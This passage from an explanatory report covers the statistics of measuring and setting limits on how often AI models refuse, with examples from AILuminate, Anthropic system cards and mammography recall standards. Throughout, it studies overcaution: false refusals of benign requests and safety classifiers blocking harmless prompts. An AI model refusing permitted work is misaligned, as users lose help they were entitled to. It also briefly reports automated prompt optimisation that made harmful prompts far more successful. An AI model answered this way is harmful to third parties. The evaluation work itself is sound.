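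That range is a Wilson interval, which suits rates close to 0% or 100%. The textbook interval, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down there. After zero refusals it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluator were certain. For a measured rate x from n prompts, Wilson's limits are

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate, and it never extends below 0% or above 100%. When a model refuses every prompt, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²).

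### Repeated runs and related prompts

All of these numbers are valid only if the prompts are independent. Evaluators often run each prompt several times because models answer partly by chance, but repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent observations.

On one biology benchmark, a model refused 15 prompts on all five runs, giving 75 refusals out of 75. If all the runs were independent, Wilson's lower limit for the refusal rate would be 75/(75 + 3.84), or 95.1%. If only the prompts are independent, the sample size is 15 and the limit is 79.6%. Running a prompt five times shows whether the model responds to it consistently, but gives little information about how the model would respond to other prompts.

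The design effect measures how much repetition reduces the information in a sample. With k runs per prompt,

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if the runs are as unlike each other as runs of different prompts, and 1 if all runs of a prompt agree. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In the biology example, a ρ of 0.5 gives a design effect of 3, an effective sample of 25 and a lower limit of 86.7%. The 75 identical results cannot reveal ρ, since they contain no variation to compare, so the evaluator has to estimate it from prompts that the model sometimes answers.

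For refusals, ρ is probably high. Jordan took the benign and controversial prompts that six models had refused once and asked each one four more times. Depending on the model, only 2% to 15% of the prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. That share varies with how one treats replies on which the two judge models disagreed. Under the loosest rule it rises to between 22% and 35%, but even then most of the prompts kept drawing refusals. With a ρ of 0.8 and five runs per prompt, the hospital would need 13,230 responses to match 3,150 independent ones, and those responses would have to come from 2,646 different prompts, only about a sixth fewer than with one run per prompt.

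Jordan's main experiment measured how much an earlier refusal changes a model's willingness to answer a smaller request. For Claude Opus 5, running 60 requests once each gave an estimate accurate to within 12.9 percentage points. Running ten requests ten times each produced more responses, but the estimate was accurate only to within 19.4 points.

The same problem affects small agent benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) counts refusals over 117 attempts at hacking challenges, with three attempts at each of 39 challenges. GPT-5.5 refused 7 of them (6%). The 95% interval is 2.9% to 11.8% if all the attempts are independent, and 1.8% to 18.1% if repeat attempts at the same challenge add no information.

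An evaluator who doesn't want to estimate ρ can use a cluster bootstrap, as described in Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026). The evaluator randomly draws as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and includes every run of each prompt drawn. They calculate the refusal rate, repeat the process many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This works well for moderate rates, but it fails for the 75 refusals, because every redrawn sample would also have a rate of 100%.

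Repeated runs of a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and so do prompts made from one template, prompts produced by one language model rewriting the same source text, and messages from a single user. The evaluator should resample these clusters whole, for example by drawing all the prompts from a template or all the messages from a user.

The contract's promise determines whether the test prompts count as a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider population of similar questions. If the buyer cares only about 250 listed prompts, the only uncertainty comes from the model's own randomness, and repeated runs average it out. But a deployment condition almost always concerns requests that nobody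 has written yet, so the choice of prompts adds uncertainty too. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population.

NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty. This separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, but it requires extra assumptions about how difficulty varies. On two reasoning tasks, a set of models averaged about 83%, but their answers to each question were more consistent on one task than on the other. An evaluator who knew this could use the budget for new questions on the more consistent task and for more repeats on the other. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used this kind of regression to handle repeated runs of the same prompts on safety and bias benchmarks.

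### Many domains at once

Setting a separate limit for each task domain multiplies the number of prompts needed. At 3,150 prompts each, 20 domains need 63,000. Separate limits also make a model that meets every limit more likely to fail the acceptance test. If such a model has a 90% chance of passing in each domain, and the results are independent, its chance of passing in all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

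To give such a model a 90% chance of passing in every domain, each test needs a power of about 99.5%, which takes roughly 5,700 prompts per domain and 115,000 in total. Few buyers can write that many realistic clinical, legal and security questions. Buyers could instead use wider bands, or set separate limits only for the few domains where a wrong refusal does the most harm.

The chance of wrongly accepting a model depends on what the buyer does when it passes in only some domains. If the buyer demands a pass in every domain, a model that breaks the limit in even one has at most a 5% chance of acceptance, so no correction is needed. If the buyer instead deploys the model in whichever domains it passes, a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit in all 20 domains has up to a 64% chance of passing in at least one. Dividing the 5% error rate by 20 brings this chance back under 5% but requires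 more prompts per domain. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a less strict alternative that limits the expected share of wrong conclusions among the positive ones. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* used it for its main comparisons. The software package in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) automatically widens its intervals when an evaluator compares several systems at once.

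A mixed model can also reduce the number of prompts needed by using data from all domains to estimate the refusal rate in each. However, this pulls each domain's estimate towards the average, which is a drawback when separate limits are meant to find the domain that differs.

### Checking again after release

An acceptance test ends in one decision, but an operator monitoring a released model checks its refusal rate every week or month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that traditional confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If the operator tests a fresh sample every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If the operator instead retests all the data collected so far each month, the tests share data and the risk grows more slowly, to about 14% after five equally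 spaced tests and 25% after twenty.

Repeated testing can also produce a false pass. A model whose refusal rate is exactly at a limit has up to a 5% chance of passing one equivalence test, and up to a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A contract that lets the supplier retest should therefore count every attempt.

The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error rate among the tests, so that each of 12 monthly tests has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm. Operators who want to check whenever they like need an "anytime-valid" method, such as keeping a running score. To detect r rising above 4%, and in particular to 6%, the operator starts the score at 1, then multiplies it by 1.5 (0.06/0.04) whenever the model refuses a request and by 0.979 (0.94/0.96) whenever it answers. If the true rate is 4% or less, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of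 it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every request and raise the alarm at 20. If r is 6% from the start, the alarm comes after about 700 requests on average. It comes later if the rate rises only after a long period within the limit, because by then the score has fallen far below 1.

Similar methods can shorten an acceptance test. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid whenever the evaluator stops testing. It also chooses which questions to ask next using predictions based on earlier models' results, and the intervals stay valid even if those predictions are poor.

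No monitoring scheme extends a certificate to a replacement model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated for one model certifies nothing about the next, and that existing sequential monitors assume a fixed model. Buyers may not notice when a model is replaced. Eight of the nine commercial models that Jordan tested had names that were not tied to a fixed version, so the provider could change the model without changing the name. An alarm on r could also mean that the users have changed, so the operator should run a labelled test before attributing the alarm to the model.

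### Errors in labelling refusals

Nobody reads thousands of responses by hand for every test, so evaluators usually have a language model or a list of phrases decide which ones are refusals. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of refusals (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 98% of answers (its specificity). If the true refusal rate is 1%, the judge reports

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%.

About two thirds of the reported refusals are answers that the judge mislabelled. The hospital would place this model near the middle of its 2% to 4% band, although the model's true refusal rate is half the required minimum. Under the same judge, a model that never refused would score 2%. Testing more prompts would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

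The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which can recover the harmful share from the overall refusal rate, also works here:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example this is 0.0093/0.93, or 1%. The denominator is again Youden's J, but for the judge rather than the model under test. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected rate grows as 1/J², so a poor judge gives very unstable results. The corrected rate can even be negative, as it would be here if the judge reported 1.5%.

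When the true refusal rate is low, even a good judge is not enough, because the evaluator also has to know the judge's specificity very precisely. If people have checked the judge on 500 answers, the standard error of the specificity is about 0.6 percentage points. This makes the corrected rate uncertain by about 1.3 points either way, even with a million test prompts. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point takes about 3,500 hand-labelled answers, more than the 3,150 responses in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and shows how to divide the human labels between refusals and answers to make the interval narrower.

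The labelled sample also has to resemble the test. Jordan checked a pair of judge models against one human reader on 100 replies, most of them chosen because they were likely to cause errors. The judges disagreed with each other on 11 replies and matched the human on 81 of the other 89. Seven of the eight errors were answers that the judges had labelled as refusals or partial refusals. There were only 29 answers, so the judges' specificity was 76%. Using that figure in the Rogan-Gladen formula would be a mistake, because most replies in an ordinary test are much easier to classify.

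Phrase matching is cheaper but can greatly overstate or understate the refusal rate. Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to six models and compared a search for stock refusal phrases at the start of each reply with the verdict of two judge models. For GPT-5 mini, the search found a refusal rate of 32.8% and the judges found 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges found 11.5%, because the model words its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was therefore nearly five times Opus 5's according to the search, but less than twice according to the judges.

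Even the judges' figures are incomplete, because refusals arise at three layers. A safety classifier run by the provider may stop a request before or during generation, the model may write a refusal itself, or a filter may remove the finished output. For Opus 5, the classifier blocked 794 of the 7,664 prompts and the model wrote 790 refusals, which is 11.5% of the prompts that were not blocked. Counting both layers gives 20.7%, almost the same as GPT-5 mini, which had no blocks. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers had labelled benign. Opus 5's refusal rate on the same prompts is therefore 7.0%, 11.5% or 20.7%, depending on how refusals are counted, and only the last figure describes what users would experience.

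A judge calibrated on one model may not work equally well on another. Fiedler tested two judges on biology questions answered by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Using a single calibration for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The phrasing of refusals differs at least as much between suppliers, as GPT-5 mini and Opus 5 show, so each model needs its own labels.

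Fiedler found that a method called PPI++ works better with a weak judge. People label a random subset of the model's own responses, and the evaluator adjusts the refusal rate in that subset by some fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the whole test and its rate on the subset. PPI++ performs poorly with very few human labels, and every correction method needs some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch of a company's customer conversations. Without human checks of what the judge misses, a reported rate of 0% places no limit on the true rate.

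When refusals are rare, reading the flagged responses is often easier than correcting the rate for the judge's errors. In the example with a true rate of 1%, the judge would flag about 92 of 3,150 responses, and a person could find the roughly 62 false flags in an afternoon. Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses would then show whether the judge is missing many refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) checked flagged responses this way and confirmed 63 of 67 as refusals.

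Their study also contains an error that no overall correction would fix. They asked models what to do in situations involving Americans or North Koreans, and searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". Llama 3.1 refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. But the original search missed 20 of the refusals about North Koreans because they contained a curly apostrophe and it looked only for a straight one. Without a fix, the ratio would have been 1.15. Because the search missed about a third of the refusals for one group and none for the other, an evaluator who compares domains or groups has to check the judge separately in each.

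## Where published thresholds come from

A larger test shows more reliably whether a model meets a limit, but someone still has to choose the limit. Published numbers come from comparisons with other developers' models, comparisons with a developer's own earlier models, round figures that researchers adopt by convention, and calculations of how much harm each kind of error (a harmful answer or a false refusal) does. A contract can adopt any of these numbers. Few are published with reasons, and most limit only one of the two errors.

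### Grades relative to other models

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI industry association MLCommons, has a detailed public grading scale. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILUMINATE* that they wanted a single grade to help non-specialists decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. The official test sends the system 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, which range from indiscriminate weapons to medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Each prompt imitates a malicious or vulnerable user. A group of evaluator models flags responses that violate the benchmark's policy, and the system's score is the percentage flagged.

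Most grades depend on how this score compares with a reference score. MLCommons sets the reference at the second-best score among "accessible" models, meaning those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows what each grade would allow if the reference score were 2%, or 240 violating responses.

| Grade | Requirement | Violating responses out of 12,000, if the reference scores 2% |
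|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference scores | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference | 720 or more |

The scale is relative so that its standards reflect what current technology can achieve. Using the worse of two accessible models as the reference guarantees that at least two of them earn Good or better. The multipliers are round numbers with descriptions attached, such as "substantially fewer" violations for Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues set the 0.1% limit beyond the reach of existing systems to encourage progress.

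MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first grades, for 15 systems from 2024. None was Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. One of the Very Good systems was Gemma 2 9B, which is an accessible model, so the reference score must have been at least twice Gemma's. If MLCommons had used the better of the two accessible models as the reference instead of the worse, every relative limit would have been at most half as high.

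A relative limit also changes when other people's models improve. If the reference score fell from 2% to 0.5%, an unchanged system that scores 1% would drop from Very Good to Fair. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, since it raises expectations over time. If the reference score fell below 0.2%, no system could earn Very Good, because any score low enough for that grade would already be Excellent.

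Errors by the evaluator models distort the absolute limit more than the relative ones. MLCommons designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. If it flagged 1% of them, a system that never broke the policy would score 1%, ten times the limit for Excellent. The same bias also raises the reference score, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, which reduces the effect on the relative grades but does not cancel it completely. With the same 1% error, a system with a true rate of 1% against a reference of 2% would deserve Very Good, but the evaluator would report about 2% and 3%, a ratio of 0.67, and the system would get Good.

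The overall grade also weights all violations equally, so an answer that gives voting hours without a disclaimer counts as much as one that helps somebody build a chemical weapon. A buyer can use the separate grades for each hazard to set stricter requirements where the harm is greater, but each grade is based on only 1,000 prompts. A system with one violation in 1,000 would earn Excellent for that hazard, although its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.56%.

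### Refusing everything would earn the top grade

AILuminate counts only violating responses and has no set of acceptable requests, so it does not measure the false refusal rate, f. A model that declined all 12,000 prompts would have a 0% violation rate and earn a grade of Excellent. For medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, the scoring guidance accepts a refusal in place of a disclaimer. The evaluator also has little to misread in a flat refusal, so the model would probably avoid the wrongful flags that lower the grades of more helpful systems.

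MLCommons guards against some of this by forbidding developers from studying the hazard topics and tuning a model to selectively refuse questions about them. It checks compliance by technical means and by asking developers for periodic declarations, and it can permanently ban those who break its rules. But the rule does not change the score, and because it is aimed at developers who tune for the test, it would not stop a cautious developer from releasing a model that refuses too much everywhere.

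The first results include Ministral 8B and Mistral Large, which MLCommons tested with and without a moderation filter. Both rose from Fair to Good with the filter. The grade does not measure how many acceptable questions the filter stopped, which a hospital choosing between the filtered and unfiltered versions would also want to know.

A low score also does not show that a model recognised the danger. In a pilot test with images, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models looked safe only because they had misunderstood the request.

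OpenAI's mental-health tests for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, drew a similar complaint. *GPT 5.5*, a blogger's review of the model's system card (a developer's public account of how it tested a model), criticizes the tests for measuring only whether a reply broke the policy, not whether it helped the user.

The grade also assumes fairly unskilled users. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to improve harmful prompts, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. A buyer who expects determined attackers therefore needs a separate limit for them.

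### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports both error rates. Anthropic sent the model clearly harmful and clearly benign prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The "harmless response rate" is the share of harmful prompts for which the reply did not assist the harm, and the over-refusal rate, f, is the share of benign prompts the model refused. The table gives both rates for the API, which developers use to reach the model without a system prompt, and for Anthropic's website, claude.ai, which adds a system prompt.

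| Model | Harmless responses, API | f, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | f, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73 | 0% | 99.53% ± 0.08 | 0.34% ± 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16 | 0.09% ± 0.02 | 98.54% ± 0.14 | 0.47% ± 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15 | 0.59% ± 0.05 | 99.20% ± 0.07 | 1.54% ± 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21 | 0.01% ± 0.01 | 99.54% ± 0.07 | 0.59% ± 0.08 |
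| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% ± 0.20 | 0.03% ± 0.02 | not offered | not offered |

Anthropic compares these rates with those of recent models and gives no pass mark. It calls Fable 5.1's results "mixed relative to Mythos 5". In July, it described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic does publish numeric marks for other tests. For example, Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test of real engineering problems, well below the 85% it would expect from a model able to replace its research staff.

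One argument for comparing a new model with an older one is that the tests keep changing. Anthropic updates its prompts between releases and reports new figures for the older models, so a fixed pass mark would become stricter or more lenient with each update. But the result depends heavily on which older model is used. If a new model's harmless response rate on the API could be at most two percentage points below the older model's, Fable 5.1 would pass against Opus 5 (1.67 points lower) but fail against Mythos 5 (2.42 points lower). If each model were compared only with the one before it, ten releases could lose nearly 20 points in total without any of them failing. Comparing every release with the same older model, rerun on the current prompts, would prevent that drift.

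A comparison also doesn't show which model is better when one rate improves and the other worsens. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity requests to its coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, is easier to judge because it improved on Haiku 4.5 in both respects. It refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests, up from 66.6%, and helped with 98.9% of permitted ones, up from 88.7%.

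Sampling error limits how finely these models can be compared. Anthropic gives no error bar for Fable 5.1's 0% on the API, but the ± 0.73 on its harmless response rate is about what 3,600 independent prompts would give. If Anthropic used a similar number of benign prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.08%, which is hard to distinguish from Opus 5's 0.09%. The coding test has only 61 harmful requests, and Anthropic ran each one ten times. If the repeats add no information, Haiku 5.5's 84.3% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 73% to 91%, a range that includes the scores of Sonnet 5.5 (85.2%), Opus 5.5 (81.0%) and Mythos 5.1 (88.5%).

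These coding results suggest that a single floor cannot work for every type of task. All four models would fail a 95% floor for coding agents, while an 80% floor would be almost meaningless for simple chat requests. Rates also differ by subject within chat. On the API, Fable 5.1's harmless response rate was 99.90% for child safety and 95.69% for disordered eating. Illegal drugs accounted for most of its overall gap with Opus 5.

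Long conversations need their own limits. For suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single requests on the API. But when a simulated user kept the conversation going, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (± 14) of conversations. The claude.ai system prompt raised that figure to 94% (± 7). A buyer who required only 99% on single requests would accept the API version without learning that it does worse in long conversations.

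Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. All the rates in the table describe models without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, such as safety classifiers. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A customer who reads f from the table will therefore underestimate how often users fail to get the full model's answer.

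### Caps by convention

Some limits are simply numbers that researchers find reasonable. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, propose making a model refuse a chosen category of request by editing less than 5% of its parameters. For each model and category, they tried a range of edit strengths and chose one that gave a high refusal rate on harmful prompts while keeping f below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal questions, which they consider grey areas.

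The paper calls the procedure "deployment-ready", but the cap only helps choose the strength of the edit and does not test whether the finished model is fit for use. The paper gives no argument for either number. The unedited models refused between 0.4% and 1.4% of harmless prompts, so a 10% cap would let that rate rise at least sevenfold.

Although the cap was applied during tuning, the edited models still refused more than 10% of harmless prompts in four of the 30 combinations of model and category in the final results. Gemma-2-9B, for example, refused 15.8% of harmless legal prompts. Perhaps the tuning prompts differed from the test prompts. A developer who wants a finished model to stay under 10% would need to tune to a lower figure.

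The looser cap on false refusals applies to health, where the method worked worst. After editing, the six models refused 14% to 66% of harmful health prompts, compared with 67% to 91% of harmful crime prompts. Researchers may understandably accept more false refusals where harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart, but a cap based on what the method can do doesn't show how many false refusals users can tolerate. A patient with an urgent question may lose more from a false refusal than someone asking about crime fiction, which would be a reason for a tighter cap on health.

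### Working out a limit from costs

A limit based on costs starts with a single request. Let C_false be the cost of refusing an acceptable request and C_harm the cost of answering a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability that the request is harmful is q, answering has an expected cost of q·C_harm and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − q)·C_false. Refusing is cheaper when

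q·C_harm > (1 − q)·C_false,

which rearranges to

q > C_false / (C_false + C_harm).

If a harmful answer is ten times as bad as a false refusal, the system should refuse whenever q, the probability that answering would cause harm, is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the harm is a mildly rude joke, half as bad as a false refusal, the system should refuse only when q is above 67%.

This rule decides individual requests. Turning it into limits on f and on the correct refusal rate, h, also requires the harmful share of traffic, p, and the system's ability to separate harmful from acceptable requests, d′. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the request's score is among harmful requests than among acceptable ones. At the refusal threshold those odds should equal C_false/C_harm. For two bell curves of equal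 spread, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at the threshold c is d′·c, so the best threshold is

c = ln[ (1 − p)·C_false / (p·C_harm) ] / d′.

The two rates follow from it:

h = Φ(d′/2 − c) and f = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x.

Suppose 2% of the clinical questions a hospital's users send are harmful, and the hospital knows that a good system can reach a d′ of 3.53, the figure for system A in the earlier examples. The table shows the limits the hospital would set under three views of how bad a harmful answer is.

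| C_harm / C_false | Refuse if q exceeds | Floor on h | Ceiling on f | Overall refusal rate, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 90.6% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 97.5% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.6% | 18.1% | 19.8% |

Only the first of the three rows fits a band of 2% to 4% on r. A hospital that chose that band because it sounded reasonable would have set the cost ratio near 10, probably without discussing it. A model with a lower d′ cannot meet the limits in that row. With a d′ of 2.4 and the same costs, for example, the best it could do is an h of about 70% and an f of about 3.1%.

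The best limits also depend on who uses the system, even though the rule for a single request does not. If p fell to 0.2% and the cost ratio stayed at 100, the best h would fall from 97.5% to 90.5% and the best f from 5.9% to 1.3%, almost the same as in the first row. When harmful requests are rarer, a suspicious-looking request is more likely to be harmless, so the system should refuse fewer such requests. A hospital that opens its system to the public may therefore need new limits on both rates, even if it weighs the costs as before.

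Two separate limits can also reject a better system. Under the first row's limits, a competitor with an h of 97% and an f of 2% would break the 1.3% ceiling, even though its errors would be equivalent to about 26 false refusals per 1,000 requests, compared with 32 for the system that defines the limits. The hospital could avoid this by limiting that combined total instead, but the contract would then have to state the relative weight of the two kinds of error.

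### Why the costs are disputed

Different people bear the two costs. The person refused bears most of C_false, while the victim of a harmful answer may be someone who never used the system. A developer bears a share of each, through customers lost to false refusals and lawsuits or bad publicity over harmful answers, and its share may not match anyone else's.

Estimating C_harm also means working out what would have happened after a refusal. If the user could find the same information with a search engine, a refusal prevents little harm, so C_harm should be small. AILuminate's scoring guidance is similar in that it generally permits answers that give only common knowledge. For catastrophic harms, there may be no past cases from which to estimate the probability or the damage.

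People can even disagree about whether an answer is harmful. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for an illegal drug and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic grades conservatively on purpose and counted such replies as failures because they gave practical detail, although many discouraged drug use. Someone who works in harm reduction might count the same reply as a success. For that person C_harm is negative, so a ceiling on such answers makes no sense.

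C_false varies as well. A shopkeeper who cannot get advice on shoplifting can ask a colleague, but a nurse dealing with an overdose may not have time to. A partial answer reduces the harm of withholding the rest. An average C_false for a whole domain hides these differences, as an average f does.

A developer's choices suggest how it weighs harmful answers against false refusals. The claude.ai system prompt cut the share of harmful prompts that Fable 5.1 assisted with from 5.33% on the API to 0.47%, and raised the false refusal rate, f, from 0% to 0.34%. If 2% of requests were harmful and real traffic resembled the test prompts, the system prompt would lead to about 97 fewer harmful answers and 333 more false refusals per 100,000 requests. It would then be worth using if a harmful answer were at least 3.4 times as bad as a false refusal. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, this break-even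 ratio would be about 70. Anthropic's benign prompts all touch on sensitive subjects, so f is probably lower in ordinary traffic, which would make the true break-even ratios lower too.

*RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, from Amazon Web Services, advises developers to map which measures conflict, set a limit on each, and record the final thresholds with the reasons for them. It gives no numbers and does not mention refusals, but the advice applies well to them. If the record showed that a 1.3% ceiling on f came from a cost ratio of 10, a critic could dispute the ratio, and the operator would know when to revise the ceiling. In radiology, panels of experts make comparable judgements.

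### Writing a limit into a contract

A buyer can make any of these numbers binding in a contract, and MLCommons lists informing purchasers as one of AILuminate's aims. A clause that requires a grade of Good should name the benchmark version, because a later version can use different prompts and a different reference. MLCommons requires developers to label results from superseded versions as "obsolete". The buyer must decide whether the supplier has to keep its grade as the reference improves or only hold it on the day of sale. The clause also needs a separate ceiling on f.

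The contract should also specify the configuration. Suppose a buyer wants a harmless response rate of at least 99% and an f of at most 0.25%. Fable 5.1 meets only the limit on f when used through the API, where the rates are 94.67% and 0%, while on claude.ai it meets only the limit on harmless responses, with rates of 99.53% and 0.34%. A supplier could appear to meet both limits by quoting the 99.53% from claude.ai and the 0% from the API. MLCommons prevents this in its own programme by requiring that any system whose results are advertised have the same weights, system prompt and refusal mechanisms as the system tested. A buyer can ask for the same and insist that the supplier measure both rates with every filter on.

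## Two-sided rate limits in medicine

For decades, medicine has set upper and lower limits on how often professionals make certain decisions. Radiologists who read screening mammograms have a recommended range for the share of women they call back for more tests. Maternity units worked for years under a recommended caesarean rate that came to be used as a target, until health authorities opposed it. Both limits apply to the overall rate rather than to the share of decisions that were right.

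### Recall rates in mammography

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts used to look for cancer in women without symptoms. If the radiologist sees something suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The American College of Radiology recommends a recall rate of 5% to 12%. According to the *OP-39 Re-specification Technical Expert Panel (TEP) Meeting Summary* (2025) from CMS, the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance scheme, a hospital with a rate below 5% may be missing cancers, while one above 12% may be putting too many healthy women through extra cost, anxiety and radiation.

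The systematic review *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* covers 11 guidelines for breast screening. All of them use the recall rate, and 10 also use the cancer detection rate, the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened. Only 5 of the 20 measures in these guidelines were ever supported by more than expert opinion. The upper limit on the recall rate is among the better supported, since observational studies suggest that above a certain rate, extra recalls do more harm than good.

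### How the experts chose the numbers

In 2010, a panel of ten expert radiologists proposed the same 5% to 12% range with a version of the Angoff method, which examiners use to set pass marks for professional licences. In its usual form, each judge estimates how likely a barely competent candidate is to answer each exam question correctly. The sum of those estimates is the judge's pass mark, and the panel averages the judges' marks.

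Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2015), in *Criteria for Identifying Radiologists with Acceptable Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance*, describe how six experts later revised the criteria. All six had served on earlier panels. They worked in three steps:

1. Each expert imagined 100 radiologists and, without seeing any performance data, wrote down the range of results that would be minimally acceptable.
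2. The group then looked at everyone's ranges next to the results of real radiologists, and saw what share of them would pass under each proposal.
3. The experts voted again, and repeated the process until they agreed.

A hospital could set refusal limits the same way, with clinicians in place of radiologists and current models in place of the imagined 100. The method records expert judgement but does not test the limits against patients' health. The second step also pulls the limits towards current practice, because experts may hesitate to fail many of their colleagues. A badly chosen limit does little damage in radiology, because a radiologist outside the range is only advised to review their own cases and consider more training. A buyer who rejects a model for missing a limit needs a stronger justification for it.

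### Why a recall rate alone was not enough

The data came from 486 American radiologists, each with at least 1,000 screening mammograms. Under the original criteria, a radiologist had to recall 5% to 12% of women, find at least 2.5 cancers per 1,000, and find cancer in 3% to 8% of the women recalled. 40% of the radiologists met all three. The revised criteria make the acceptable recall rate depend on how many cancers the radiologist finds, and 62% met them.

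| Cancers found per 1,000 women | Acceptable recall rate | Required share of recalled women with cancer | Radiologists who qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 3% to 20% | None set | 13% |
| 4 to under 6 | 3% to 15% | At least 3% | 31% |
| 2.5 to under 4 | 5% to 12% | 3% to 8% | 18% |

A recall rate of 14% is now acceptable from a radiologist who finds five cancers per 1,000 women, but not from one who finds three. The experts put detection first because screening saves lives only by finding cancers early. The third column tightens some of the limits. For example, a radiologist who finds 2.5 cancers per 1,000 women can recall at most 8.3% of them, because at any higher rate fewer than 3% of those recalled would have cancer.

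Under the original criteria, a radiologist could also fail for being too accurate. If a radiologist recalled 7% of women and found 6.5 cancers per 1,000 women screened, 9.3% of the recalled women would have cancer, which is above the 8% limit. That result meets the revised criteria.

Miglioretti and colleagues also set limits on sensitivity and specificity, the counterparts of h and 1 − f, for clinics that can measure them. The original criteria capped specificity at 95%, so the false-alarm rate had to be at least 5%. Of the 350 radiologists with enough cancer cases to assess, 44 exceeded that cap, and half of those 44 met the 75% standard for sensitivity. The experts decided that these radiologists were performing acceptably, so they removed the cap for anyone with a sensitivity of at least 80% and raised it to 97% for those between 75% and 80%. A very low false-alarm rate had been a reasonable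 cause for suspicion, since the other half of the 44 missed too many cancers, but it was a poor substitute for measuring sensitivity.

Most clinics have no such choice. If a woman gets a negative result and another hospital finds her cancer months later, the first clinic may never hear about it. Measuring sensitivity requires a link to a cancer registry, which few American clinics had. A clinic can calculate its recall rate and cancer detection rate using only its own records and follow-up on the women it recalled.

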